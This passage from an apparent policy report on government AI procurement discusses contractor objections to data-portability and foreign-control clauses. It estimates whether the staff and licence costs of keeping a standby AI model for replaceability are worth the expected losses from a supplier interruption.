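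The association also opposed the June draft's rules on moving data. The rules required contractors to export government data in open or standard formats and provide tools for moving it, and barred extra charges that would materially impair the move. The association argued that the rules might force companies to take apart larger products or reveal how they work, and wanted standard export tools to be enough. Those tools would be enough for most agencies, provided that another system can read the exported data. An agency can check this before signing by exporting a hundred sample cases and loading them into another system. It should also agree on a price for the export, because a supplier that can't charge for it separately may raise its main price.

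Strict terms might defeat their purpose by reducing the number of suppliers. PSC (2026), another contractors' association, called the June draft's duties unworkable for developers of open-weight models, who often have no contract with the agency or its integrator. The final clause relaxes its rules on foreign control for models whose code and training data are also public, but not for those with only public weights. This could make it harder to buy an open-weight standby through a contractor.

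Reactions to the final version were milder. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, a technology industry group, saw many improvements but said some terms "could hamper technology companies from participating in the public sector marketplace" (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). It is too early to know whether any companies have stayed away.

### Whether replaceability is worth the cost

A second licence used to be an obvious expense, but usage-based prices have made it cheap. OpenAI's government offer moved from a flat fee to charges based on use in September, according to Robles (2026), in *GSA unveils new, token-based OneGov discount with OpenAI*. GSA's October deal for Claude has no minimum purchase, as Wilkinson (2026), in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*, reports. At the earlier price of $0.16 per claim, sending 40 claims a day to a standby costs only

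40 × $0.16 × 250 = $1,600 a year.

Staff time costs far more. Suppose testing and approving the standby takes 100 staff days a year at $600 each, or $60,000. One engineer, paid $150,000 a year, maintains the gateway for all forty applications, which adds $3,750 for each. The total for the benefits application is about $65,000 a year.

Without a standby, the agency would go 30 working days without a model while it tested and approved a replacement. The delays would cost

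$18,000 × 30 × 31 = $16.7 million.

The preparation would pay for itself if it prevented one such interruption about every 250 years. Even if each day's delay cost $1 per claim instead of $15, preventing one every 17 years would be enough.

Giving up a supplier's special features can cost more. Suppose one feature lets each caseworker clear 21 claims a day instead of 20. The agency could then handle its 4,000 daily claims with about 190 caseworkers rather than 200, saving roughly $760,000 a year. Avoiding the feature to keep the model replaceable would be worthwhile only if it prevented a 30-day interruption at least once every 22 years. The agency would do better to use the feature and keep a plainer version of the application ready for the standby.

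Shared platforms can lose much more than 5%. The official who complained about GenAI.mil's missing API also pays for Claude privately, and told Vincent that 20 minutes with it at home gets as much done as four hours on government systems. That is one person's estimate, and slow government systems may explain part of the difference. But if an agency's approved tools are too limited, staff may do official work on models that aren't in its inventory.

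Some applications don't justify a standby. If 100 employees each save 10 minutes a day with a tool that summarises meetings, losing it costs about $670 a day at $40 an hour, or $20,000 over 30 working days. If testing a standby costs $10,000 a year, it breaks even only if the agency expects a loss of that size every two years. The agency can put this tool behind the gateway without a standby and have staff write their own summaries until a replacement is ready.
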